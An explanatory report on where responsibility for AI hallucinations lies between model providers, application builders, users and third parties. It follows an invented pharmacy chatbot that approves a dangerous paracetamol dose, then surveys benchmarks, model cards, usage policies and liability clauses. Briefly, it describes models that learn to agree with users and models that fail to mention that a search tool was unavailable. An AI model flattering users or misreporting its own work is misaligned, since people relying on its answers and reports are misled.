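# Passing responsibility for AI misinformation from model providers to application builders

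## The companies between an AI model and its reader

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from a vast body of existing writing. Few companies can afford to train one, so most businesses that want one rent or download another company's model and build their own product on it. The model provider is the company that trains and releases the model. The application builder is the company that makes the product (much of the literature says "downstream deployer", but European Union law uses "deployer" in a different sense). The user is the person who reads the output or acts on it. There may also be an affected third party, someone harmed by a false output who never opened the product or saw a warning on it.

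All of these models sometimes produce untrue statements, often called hallucinations, in the same fluent prose as the true ones. Providers openly describe known weaknesses in documents called model cards or system cards, tell customers in their terms to check outputs, and leave much of the work of preventing harm to builders. Builders often add a warning near the chat window and leave much of the work to users. Passing the work along might give it to the people best placed to do it, or it might just shift the blame without reducing the number of false statements.

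Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes three ways a business can get an AI system. It can build one in-house, send requests to another company's model through an API (a channel by which one program calls another), or have a supplier build or adjust one for it. Some providers also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's involvement. Actual supply chains are more complicated than these categories. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found links among about 9,700 organisations, many of which were suppliers in some deals and customers in others.

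### A wrong dose

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The chain rents the model through an API, writes the instructions that make it answer as a pharmacy assistant, and connects it to the shop's product pages. A woman whose father has back pain asks whether he can take four 500 mg paracetamol tablets at once, morning and evening. The chatbot replies that he can, because the total of 4,000 mg is the daily maximum. The answer is wrong because a single dose should not exceed 1,000 mg. She passes the advice on to her father, who has also been taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. He follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

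The chatbot's mistake is real. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put a Reddit user's question to GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. The model approved taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day, because it checked only the daily total.

In the invented case, the provider trained a model that confuses the two limits. The pharmacy chain chose that model and let it answer questions about doses on its website. The daughter is the user, and she reasonably trusted a pharmacy's website. Her father is the affected third party.

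Blame can be harder to place than this. Suppose the chain's product page gives only the daily maximum, and the single-dose limit is in a leaflet that the chatbot's search step never fetches. The model also tends to add up totals. Either problem alone might have done no harm. Neumann and Singh describe this kind of build-up in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves messages about deadlines, another classifies the exchange as a mental health crisis, and the model writes a reply to match. The company ends up with a formal report on a passing moment of stress.

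### Why models produce false statements

AI models produce misinformation partly because of how developers train and grade them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model cannot tell incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure in training will make it produce some incorrect ones. Grading then rewards guessing, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, which is above zero only when the model is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues, three of the four of them at OpenAI, want the dominant benchmarks rescored so that they no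 longer reward guessing.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is a mathematical proof that every language model will produce false output for some possible input. This is a strong result, but it is of little use to a pharmacy because it does not give the error rate on questions about paracetamol. The second is that people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree. This matters when a daughter asks whether four tablets are all right, because she is partly hoping for a yes.

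Providers largely determine how readily their models guess, and current models differ a great deal. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual recall, defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, answered partially or admitted it couldn't answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. When Carbon came out in early November, Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, put its low tendency to hallucinate in the headline. The 11% leaves out the questions Carbon got right, so it isn't the chance that any given answer is false, though a buyer could easily read it that way.

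The benchmark's other scores are more informative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but its net score is only 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than two thirds of those it didn't get right. By the same calculation, Carbon got roughly 59% right and under 5% wrong. Carbon is probably the better choice for a pharmacy's dose questions because, although it gets fewer right, it usually declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

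### Error rates depend on the application

The best models now do well on easy material. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind test, measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. The leader scores 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, which means it got about one easy question in thirteen wrong at least once. On simple patient questions about 20 cancer drugs, Microsoft's Copilot averaged 92.7% accuracy and Google's Gemini 97.6% in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) recorded no hallucinations in stroke-care conversations from five of the models it tested in June 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's o3, tested the previous October, had produced nine.

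Results are very different on harder tasks. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) tested AI agents on multi-step legal tasks, and the best set-up hallucinated at least once in 89.0% of runs. An agent that made 50 independent statements, each with a 4.3% chance of being false, would score about the same. The figure is therefore compatible with a fairly low error rate per statement, though a lawyer would still have to find the false ones.

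Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *HalluHard*. They note that GPT-5 with web search had reached 95.1% on a well-known set of short factual questions. They then held long conversations with models about court cases, medical guidelines, research papers and code, and checked the models' claims against the cited sources. About 30% of the claims failed, even for the strongest configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Newer models have since replaced both, so the gap between the two kinds of task is more useful to a builder than either number.

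Dose questions are harder for AI models than they look. Kousar and colleagues asked eight models 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen doses, and the models wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibit. Two models with nearly the same overall accuracy, 53.0% and 54.3%, approved 14.0% and 48.2% of the prohibited doses, so a chain that chose a model on accuracy alone could get more than three times as many dangerous answers. Most of the eight models are small or old, and a chain that paid for a leading model would probably get better results, although GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the eight, still approved 14.9%.

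The builder's choices also affect the error rate. Supplying the drug facts with each question made the models in that test more accurate, but it could also make them overlook missing information, such as the time of the last dose. Making a model answer from supplied documents is called grounding. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) found that grounded legal systems hallucinated in 0% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model, the search method and the type of question. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, rheumatology chatbots that worked from clinical guidelines gave incorrect and potentially harmful answers 6.0% of the time, as graded by another language model. One chatbot denied that any drug of a certain class was approved for a spinal disease, because the guideline its builders had uploaded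 predated the approval.

The quality of an answer can also depend on the reader. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* used data from real elderly patients and found that answers varied with the language of the question. They also got worse as kidney function fell and the number of medicines rose, so they were worst for the patients who most needed good advice. Where the reader lives can matter too. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

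### What each party can see and change

Neumann and Singh observe that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about knowledge in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*: developers know how their models can fail but not how people will use them, while users know how they will use the models but may not know how they can fail. In the pharmacy example, control and knowledge are divided as follows.

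| | Training data | Error rates | Context of use | The reader's situation | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Knows what went in | Has its own test results, rarely the rate in a particular product | Knows little beyond what customers disclose | Knows almost nothing | Training, readiness to guess, built-in safeguards, contract terms, timing of new versions |
| **Application builder** (the pharmacy chain) | Knows only what the provider publishes | Can measure them on its own questions | Knows it well, having chosen it | Knows what the customer types, plus any records it holds | Choice of model, instructions, supplied documents, blocked topics, on-screen warnings, referral to a pharmacist |
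| **User** (the daughter) | Knows nothing | Sees only the errors she happens to notice | Knows why she is asking | Knows a good deal, but not about the cold remedy | What she asks and mentions, whether she checks the answer |
| **Affected third party** (the father) | Knows nothing | Knows nothing | May not know that a chatbot gave the advice | Knows his own medicines best | Whether he takes the tablets |

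The builder cannot rely on published figures for its entry under error rates. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, within about a day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying documentation did not even give the number of test items. That documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), explains that the factuality tests use conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged errors, and cautions against reading the results as rates in ordinary use. This caution is fair, but it leaves the pharmacy without a number it can use.

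Average error rates hide differences between models. In *LegalHalluLens* (2026), four quite different models reading contracts had error rates between 50.9% and 56.5%, too close together to help a buyer choose between them. Counting invented clauses as well as misreported ones moved Gemini 3 Flash from best of the four to worst.

So the chain has to run its own tests, and the results go out of date. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with nested exceptions, could not reproduce several of its own results six weeks later with the same prompt and set-up. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so a chain that tested its chatbot in May may be running a different version by July.

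Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks stay hidden from the business at the end of the chain: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; suppliers may not know that they have created a risk; or the risk arises only when the parts are combined. Disclosure would remove only the first reason. Brown adds that small firms may lack the power or skill to fix a problem even when they spot it, so they need a way to send it back up the chain to whoever can.

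Often the same company provides the model and deploys the chatbot. Cen and colleagues give OpenAI as an example. For ChatGPT, it trains the model, writes the instructions, sees the conversations and designs the screen, so the first two rows of the table merge and the company can pass responsibility only to the user. Such a company also has protections that its customers may not get. OpenAI uses standard instructions in all its own products to prevent deceptive behaviour, while a pharmacy that rents the model writes its own instructions. OpenAI left out its standard instructions when it tested for that behaviour.

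### Accident and deception

The chatbot's answer about the tablets is a false output. It becomes misinformation, which is false information that reaches people by accident or on purpose, once it reaches the daughter. Disinformation is the deliberate kind. Suppose a seller of herbal painkillers has the same model write fifty fake testimonials from pharmacists. The model hasn't malfunctioned, and neither grounding nor a warning that outputs may be wrong will help, because the seller knows the testimonials are false and wants them that way. It might help if the model refuses, the provider closes the seller's account, or the text carries provenance marking, a visible or machine-readable sign that AI generated it. But the provider has no account to close if the seller runs an open-weight model on their own computer. None of these measures would have helped the daughter, who already knew she was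 talking to a chatbot.

A model can also misreport its own work, which OpenAI treats separately from factual error. One of its tests sets a task that needs web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model fails to mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as its successor, Astra. A pharmacy chatbot would be doing the same thing if it claimed to have checked the product page when the lookup had failed. The remedy is also different. The chain's software can check its own logs to see whether the lookup happened.

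### Preventing, informing and paying

Being "responsible" for a false output can mean at least three things. Someone with a duty to prevent harm must act before the answer goes out, for instance by blocking any reply that approves more than the labelled dose. Someone with a duty to inform must pass on what they know. The provider would tell the chain that its model confuses single-dose and daily limits, and the chain would tell the customer that the chatbot makes mistakes. Whoever is liable for the loss must pay for the father's time in hospital.

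These can fall to different parties. A contract can move liability from one company to another, but it can't give the pharmacy the ability to retrain the model. A warning may satisfy a duty to inform without stopping the chatbot from approving the same doses. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulated businesses such as banks, would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible. They would also have regulators give more weight to what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. On that view, the pharmacy chain is primarily responsible for the wrong dose because it let the chatbot discuss doses. The provider's share of responsibility grows if it knew of the confusion and didn't disclose it.

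Any scheme that relies on informing people works poorly for the father. Nobody in the chain communicates with him, so a warning reaches him only if his daughter repeats it along with the dose.

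## Limitation warnings in model documentation

A provider can tell builders about a model's weaknesses in several kinds of document. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, training, testing and weaknesses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format at Google in 2019. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, adopted it after they moved there (Chae, Kim and colleagues, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). A system card describes a model together with the safeguards around it, and a developer guide explains how to build on it. Any of these can state the model's intended use, such as "for research only".

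A warning is useful to the pharmacy chain if it helps the chain decide whether or how to use a model. Suppose a provider disclosed that its model wrongly approves one in seven doses above the labelled limit, and a higher share in Polish. The chain could block dose questions, pick another model, or send Polish speakers straight to a pharmacist. A warning that the model "may produce inaccurate information" doesn't help with any of these choices, because it is true of every model the chain could buy.

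### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's early model cards contained blunt warnings about accuracy. In its 2019 card for GPT-2, the company said that such models do not distinguish fact from fiction, so it did not support uses that required the text to be true. A business that needed accurate text, such as a pharmacy, could have followed that warning by not using GPT-2. A year later, OpenAI was inviting businesses to build on GPT-3 through an API, while warning in the model's card that it tended to produce falsehoods and express them confidently.

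When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's internal factuality tests, and it charted results for nine categories, including history, science and code. OpenAI advised great care in high-stakes uses but left builders to choose a method, such as human review, grounding or avoiding those uses altogether. It did not disclose the model's size or training data. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding information, and argues that such gaps make a model harder to audit.

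Over four years, OpenAI's advice changed from "don't use this for facts" to "decide for yourself how to use it safely". The models had become far more accurate, so the old advice would have ruled out many reasonable products. But a builder needs to know much more about a model to follow the new advice.

### What recent documents offer a pharmacy

By September 2026 OpenAI was presenting health as a use for its models. The health section of the GPT-6 Astra system card begins with the statement that chatbots can "empower consumers to better understand their health".

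The scores in that section are hard for a pharmacy to use, although they look like what it needs. HealthBench is a public test that grades answers against lists of criteria. On one version, HealthBench Consensus, Astra scores 95.5 out of 100 and the older GPT-5.6 Terra scores 95.1. In the study by Kousar and colleagues, Terra wrongly approved 14.9% of prohibited doses. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests measure different things. But a pharmacy chain that read only the card would have no reason to suspect that Terra had trouble with doses.

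HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, separates the models better: Astra scores 64.7 and Terra 57.7. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and longer answers lose 1.47 points for every additional 500 characters. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its raw score of 68.2 by about 3.5 points. The adjustment is sensible, but neither the raw nor the adjusted score is the share of answers that were right. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the test.

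The section on hallucinations is much shorter. OpenAI uses its set of user-flagged conversations to count how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. It describes no breakdown by subject or language. The test is also limited for a pharmacy, because users can flag only the mistakes they notice. The daughter believed the chatbot, so she would have had no reason to flag its answer at the time. It might help a builder to know that Astra's improvement over its predecessor is especially large at the fastest settings, which a business might well choose for a chat window.

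OpenAI included the same user-flagged test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its October card for two other models, and released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. It thus published three cards in eleven weeks, not counting corrections. A chain of responsibility that relied on these cards would need someone to keep reading the new cards and corrections as they came out.

Google and Meta have given vaguer warnings. In its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google lists hallucinations among the general limitations of foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes), but doesn't say how often they occur or on which subjects. Meta's card for Llama 4, an open-weight model from April 2025, is more explicit about who should do the testing. Meta warns that nobody can predict the model's outputs in advance and that some may be inaccurate, so developers should run safety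 tests tailored to their own applications before deploying it. This is reasonable up to a point, since Meta can't know that someone will use Llama to answer questions about paracetamol, but it gives the pharmacy no hint about what to test first.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared documents from five leading developers and judged that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed system-level reporting. They highlight topics including cyberattack exercises, reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) and the model's own welfare. These topics may matter a lot for other reasons, but they won't help a pharmacist decide whether to let a chatbot discuss doses.

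Providers could do more than this, even though they cannot test every use. OpenAI published factuality results by category in 2023, and it could presumably sort its collection of flagged errors by topic and language. A pharmacy chain building an application has no such collection until its own customers have received wrong answers.

### The Gemma case

In October 2025 US Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to complain about Gemma, the company's family of small open-weight models. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had replied with a detailed story of misconduct and links to news articles that didn't exist. "There has never been such an accusation," she wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*. She called the answer an act of defamation and said "hallucination" was too harmless a word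 for it. At a Senate hearing she had also challenged a Google representative over child abuse allegations that Gemma had invented about her and the activist Robby Starbuck, who has sued Google.

Google responded in a public post on 1 November. It had been offering Gemma through an API and through AI Studio, a website for developers where users first had to attest that they were developers. Google said it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, which it had never intended. It removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available through the API.

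The statement of intended use did not keep the public from using Gemma. TechRadar explains that people who came across the model treated it like ChatGPT or Gemini, Google's consumer chatbot. That seems right, since people will ask questions on a website that has a box for them and a model that answers.

Google's distinction between developers and consumers doesn't help the pharmacy chain either. The chain is a developer, so it can still use Gemma through the API, and its customers will constantly ask factual questions. Google's warning in Gemma's model card is more useful: the models are not knowledge bases and may generate incorrect or outdated statements. A careful builder could take that as a reason to supply the drug facts itself, although the card doesn't include an estimate of how often Gemma would still get them wrong.

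On 21 November, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published extracts from a second letter under the title *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). By her account, Google had replied that all large language models unavoidably hallucinate and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough to reduce the risk. She objected that developers had already copied the model into hundreds of applications, and that nothing Google did to AI Studio would stop them from distributing it. She also asked Gemini the same question, and it did not make up any allegations. From this she concluded that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had chosen to release Gemma without the safeguards.

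She is right about the copies, but the same point counts against her remedy. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them, which would not have stopped the downloaded copies from running.

Blackburn's comparison with Gemini is less convincing. Gemma is a lightweight model without Gemini's search tools, so one good answer from Gemini doesn't prove that Google could have made Gemma equally reliable. But Google could probably have trained Gemma to decline questions about crimes by named people. Every downloaded copy would have kept that behavior unless a developer trained it out, whereas a builder can copy a model without passing on its model card. Warnings could do little for Blackburn in any case, since she, like the father, was an affected third party.

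### What audits find

Gemma is one of the better-documented open-weight models. Chae and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and searched their documentation for keywords from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards institute. They found more of them in Google's and Meta's model cards than in those of some other big developers, such as Alibaba's Qwen team. All but two of the models had a card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. But in the safety sections, developers often gave only broad disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without saying what they had tested or which failures they had seen.

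False output doesn't seem to be a priority in these cards. The most common topics were information security (288 of the 500 models), weapons of mass destruction (256), and harmful bias (183). NIST's list also includes hallucination, which it calls "confabulation". Since it isn't among the top three, at most 183 models have cards that mention it in the words the researchers searched for.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards collected from Hugging Face in October 2022, using keywords to detect which sections developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards had something on training, and 17.4% had something on limitations. More than half of the models on the site had no card at all. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) similarly found that 60.38% of 55,280 models had no card.

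In Liang and colleagues' data, popular models were more likely to have limitations sections, which appeared in 39% of the top 100 cards. But much of that text was self-protective. Of those sections, 89.2% contained a disclaimer, such as a notice that the model was "not intended for production", compared with 11.6% of limitations sections overall. Only about a quarter of the sections discussed limitations of the model itself. Chae and colleagues found no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its documentation covered, but they looked only at popular models, so the two results may be compatible.

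Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, report a figure very close to the 2022 one. They ran an automatic extraction tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, and it found technical limitations for 16.74% of them. The tool probably missed a lot, since it found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas the 2023 study found one in more than half of the cards. The true share of models with documented limitations may therefore be a good deal higher, so the similar figures don't establish that nothing has changed in four years. The difference between groups is more believable. The tool found limitations for 49% of models that came with both a research paper and a named dataset, and for 7% of models with neither.

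Mamirov and colleagues graded 100 Hugging Face model cards for depth and found that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in detail. The developers also used 97 different headings for usage information, so a builder searching for a warning may miss it. The researchers then had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models, with up to four points for each model's disclosures about hallucinations. The models lost 124 of the 200 available points. This kind of grading is rough, but it cost less than three dollars in total, so a pharmacy chain could easily try it on the models it was considering.

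*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) relies much more on human checking. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 about the resources that went into a model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36.

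Some of the fall may come from changes to the test, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added new companies. But some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both have long since been replaced, but *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) still cited the 2025 edition in November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks.

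Overall transparency scores for the same company can differ widely. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80% in the same month that Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. The two teams looked at different versions of its Grok model and used different criteria. Mamirov and colleagues allotted 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks, while a third of Wan and colleagues' indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs. Neither score measures how accurate a model is. In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues merged their earlier indicators on limitations into a group about risks in general, which rewards a company for disclosing the risks it considered and how it tested for them. A company could satisfy every indicator in that group without publishing an error rate for any particular subject.

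According to the index, no company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model may do better on questions it has already seen than on a pharmacy's questions, so builders should treat published test scores as optimistic. The three companies that scored highest on the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask for better documentation and get it, although Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as business-focused, was in the middle group.

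Writing a better model card is fairly quick. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes over each. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, using 92 similar models as a control, and found a moderate increase. A developer who documents a model properly may therefore gain some users. The experiment didn't measure whether those users went on to build more accurate products. Forty minutes is only enough time to write down what is already known about a model. To warn a pharmacy about errors in doses, someone would first have to test the model's answers about them.

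## Usage policies and contract terms

A builder must accept the provider's contract to rent a model, whereas it can ignore a model card. The main agreement covers fees, liability and termination. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model and what safeguards they must add. A government department may be able to negotiate, but a pharmacy chain that signs up online gets the standard terms.

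### Rules against deception

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also prohibit defamation and election interference, but they don't use the word "misinformation", which appeared in the January 2024 version in a rule against intentionally misleading people. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) still has "misinformation" in a heading, but four of the five items under it end with "in order to deceive".

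The seller of herbal painkillers who orders fifty fake testimonials breaks both companies' rules, but the pharmacy chain breaks neither, because nobody there meant to mislead the daughter. If the rules banned all false output, almost every customer would be in breach within days. Providers therefore deal with honest mistakes elsewhere in the contract, mostly by making the customer responsible for them.

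Usage policies vary a lot between providers. Kevin Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers for *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) and counted 127 distinct restrictions. A builder that switches models may find that its product breaks a rule that didn't apply before. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. The rules have changed since then. In October 2025 OpenAI adopted a single set of rules for all its products, and a year later it rewrote the rule that matters most to a pharmacy.

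### Medical advice

OpenAI once barred customers from giving tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional and a disclosure that AI was involved and had limitations. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *API usage policy*, the developer of an increasingly popular medical app quoted that rule and asked how a professional was supposed to review private chat messages as they streamed. The question is fair, because if a pharmacist had to approve every message, the chatbot would be slower than texting the pharmacist directly and offer little advantage over it.

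By late 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* no longer mentioned disclosure in the rule on tailored advice that requires a licence, and required only "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The current version keeps that phrase but directs the rule at builders, who may not build or offer tools that give other people such advice without that involvement. Builders also may not imply that the AI itself has professional credentials, so a pharmacy chain couldn't call its chatbot "your online pharmacist".

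OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement". The chain employs pharmacists, so it could have one approve every answer, have one write and test the chatbot's dose rules, or put a "talk to a pharmacist" button beside the chat. Any of these might count. The button wouldn't have helped the daughter, though, because she believed the answer and had no reason to press it. The rule may not apply to her question at all. Reading a dose off a packet doesn't require a licence, but deciding what a particular man with back pain can take is closer to a pharmacist's job.

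Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy was stricter. If a consumer product gave healthcare advice, a qualified professional had to review the advice before it went out, and the builder had to disclose that it was using AI.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit customers from using the service "to provide medical advice", whether or not a professional is involved. They also prohibit using it on a website "likely to be accessed by" people under 18, which probably rules out a pharmacy's public website. The chain could still use Gemini through Google Cloud, which has a separate contract.

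OpenAI adds in its *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, that it doesn't intend customers to use its services to diagnose or treat health conditions. Two months earlier, in the GPT-6 Astra system card, it had presented health as a use for its models. These positions are compatible, since explaining a medicine leaflet isn't treatment. But a builder can't tell from either document whether answering "can he take four tablets?" counts as treatment.

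### Who has to check the answers

All three providers make the customer responsible for accuracy. OpenAI's standard services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating whether they are accurate. The earlier version, the *Business Terms*, listed "utilizing human review as appropriate" as part of this responsibility, but OpenAI has since dropped the phrase. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* still require the customer to decide where human review is appropriate. Google leaves the customer to choose the right "factuality tools".

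This is reasonable, because the provider hasn't seen the pharmacy's product pages and doesn't know that the single-dose limit is in a leaflet the chatbot never fetches. But none of the three providers commits in these terms to an error rate or to publishing test results on doses. OpenAI does promise to notify customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", after which they have five business days to decide whether to leave. However, an increase in dose errors might not count as reduced functionality, and OpenAI would have to notice it first.

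One of Google's rules could hinder checking. If the chain grounds Gemini's answers in Google Search, it can't modify them or insert anything into them without Google's written permission. So the chain couldn't correct a dose in the text, although it could presumably withhold the whole answer. Google also forbids customers to "analyze" these answers, presumably to stop competitors from mining its search results. But read literally, the rule would also stop the chain from testing them for dangerous doses.

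### Disclaimers and liability caps

The table compares OpenAI's standard agreement with Anthropic's and with the version of OpenAI's agreement approved in April 2026 by the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies.

| | OpenAI, standard (May 2025) | OpenAI, US government (April 2026) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks accuracy** | Customer | Customer | Customer, who must also warn users |
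| **Promise that outputs are accurate** | None | None | None |
| **Cap on the provider's liability** | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same | The same |
| **Main exceptions to the cap** | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | The same, plus fraud and any injury or death caused by the provider's negligence | Indemnities |
| **Claims the customer must cover for the provider** | Claims about its application or content, or a breach of the agreement | None | Claims about its inputs or data, or a breach of the usage rules |
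| **Suspension for breaking the usage policy** | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI has since updated its standard agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary on a website that tracks companies' terms, reports the same 12-month cap in the version dated 1 January 2026.

Suppose the chain's chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a year at five cents each. The chain pays the provider $10,000 a year, so it could normally recover at most $10,000, even if the father's treatment and lost earnings came to $400,000. If the provider halved its prices, the cap would eventually halve too, although a wrong dose would be just as dangerous. Both companies also exclude indirect losses, which might include whatever the chain has to pay the father. To recover anything, the chain has to show that the provider broke a promise or a legal duty, which is hard when the provider has promised nothing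 about accuracy.

If a provider knew that its model confused single-dose and daily limits and didn't disclose this, a customer on OpenAI's terms could argue that the liability cap didn't apply because of its exception for gross negligence. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, although their cap applies only as far as the law allows.

OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". If a system card counts as documentation, customers could hold OpenAI to an error rate published there, such as one for questions about doses. A warning that the model may be inaccurate creates no such commitment, so the promise may give OpenAI a reason to keep its warnings vague.

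The government got better terms on injuries, probably more because of procurement law than hard bargaining. US law, for example, restricts agencies from making open-ended promises to pay someone else's losses, which would explain why OpenAI removed the requirement that the customer indemnify it. The clause on accuracy is the same in both versions, so the government still has to check the answers itself.

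### Copyright claims and wrong doses

An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses from a specified kind of claim. AI providers began offering indemnities because business customers worried that a model might reproduce copyrighted work. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Anthropic began offering this protection in late 2023, after Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others.

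These indemnities don't cover false statements. Anthropic will defend a customer against claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or the resulting output, violates "any third-party intellectual property right". OpenAI also limits its indemnity for API output to intellectual property, and Google Cloud does the same, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, another automated summary. The provider might therefore pay for a lawsuit if the pharmacy chain's chatbot copied a page from a drug guide word for word, but not if the chatbot got the dose on that page wrong and someone ended up in hospital.

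Even the copyright protection may not fully cover this chatbot. OpenAI's protection excludes output that the customer combined with products or services from elsewhere, and Anthropic's excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other companies' content. Grounding combines the model's output with the chain's own documents, so a builder that grounds its chatbot to reduce errors might lose some protection against copyright claims.

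OpenAI's standard agreement also requires the chain to indemnify it, which means covering OpenAI's damages and legal fees in any third-party claim related to the chain's application. If the father sued OpenAI, the chain would be expected to pay. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the chain could owe OpenAI many times the $10,000 maximum that OpenAI would normally owe the chain in the earlier example. Under Anthropic's terms, the chain would have to pay only if the claim related to the inputs or to a breach of the usage rules. The daughter's question counts as an input, so the two companies could argue about whether the chain had to pay.

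The pharmacy chain therefore risks having to pay for a wrong dose itself or through its insurance. Before it lets the chatbot discuss doses, it should ask its insurer whether the policy covers chatbot advice. The father signed nothing, so these terms don't settle what he can claim, and courts decide whether such terms affect him.

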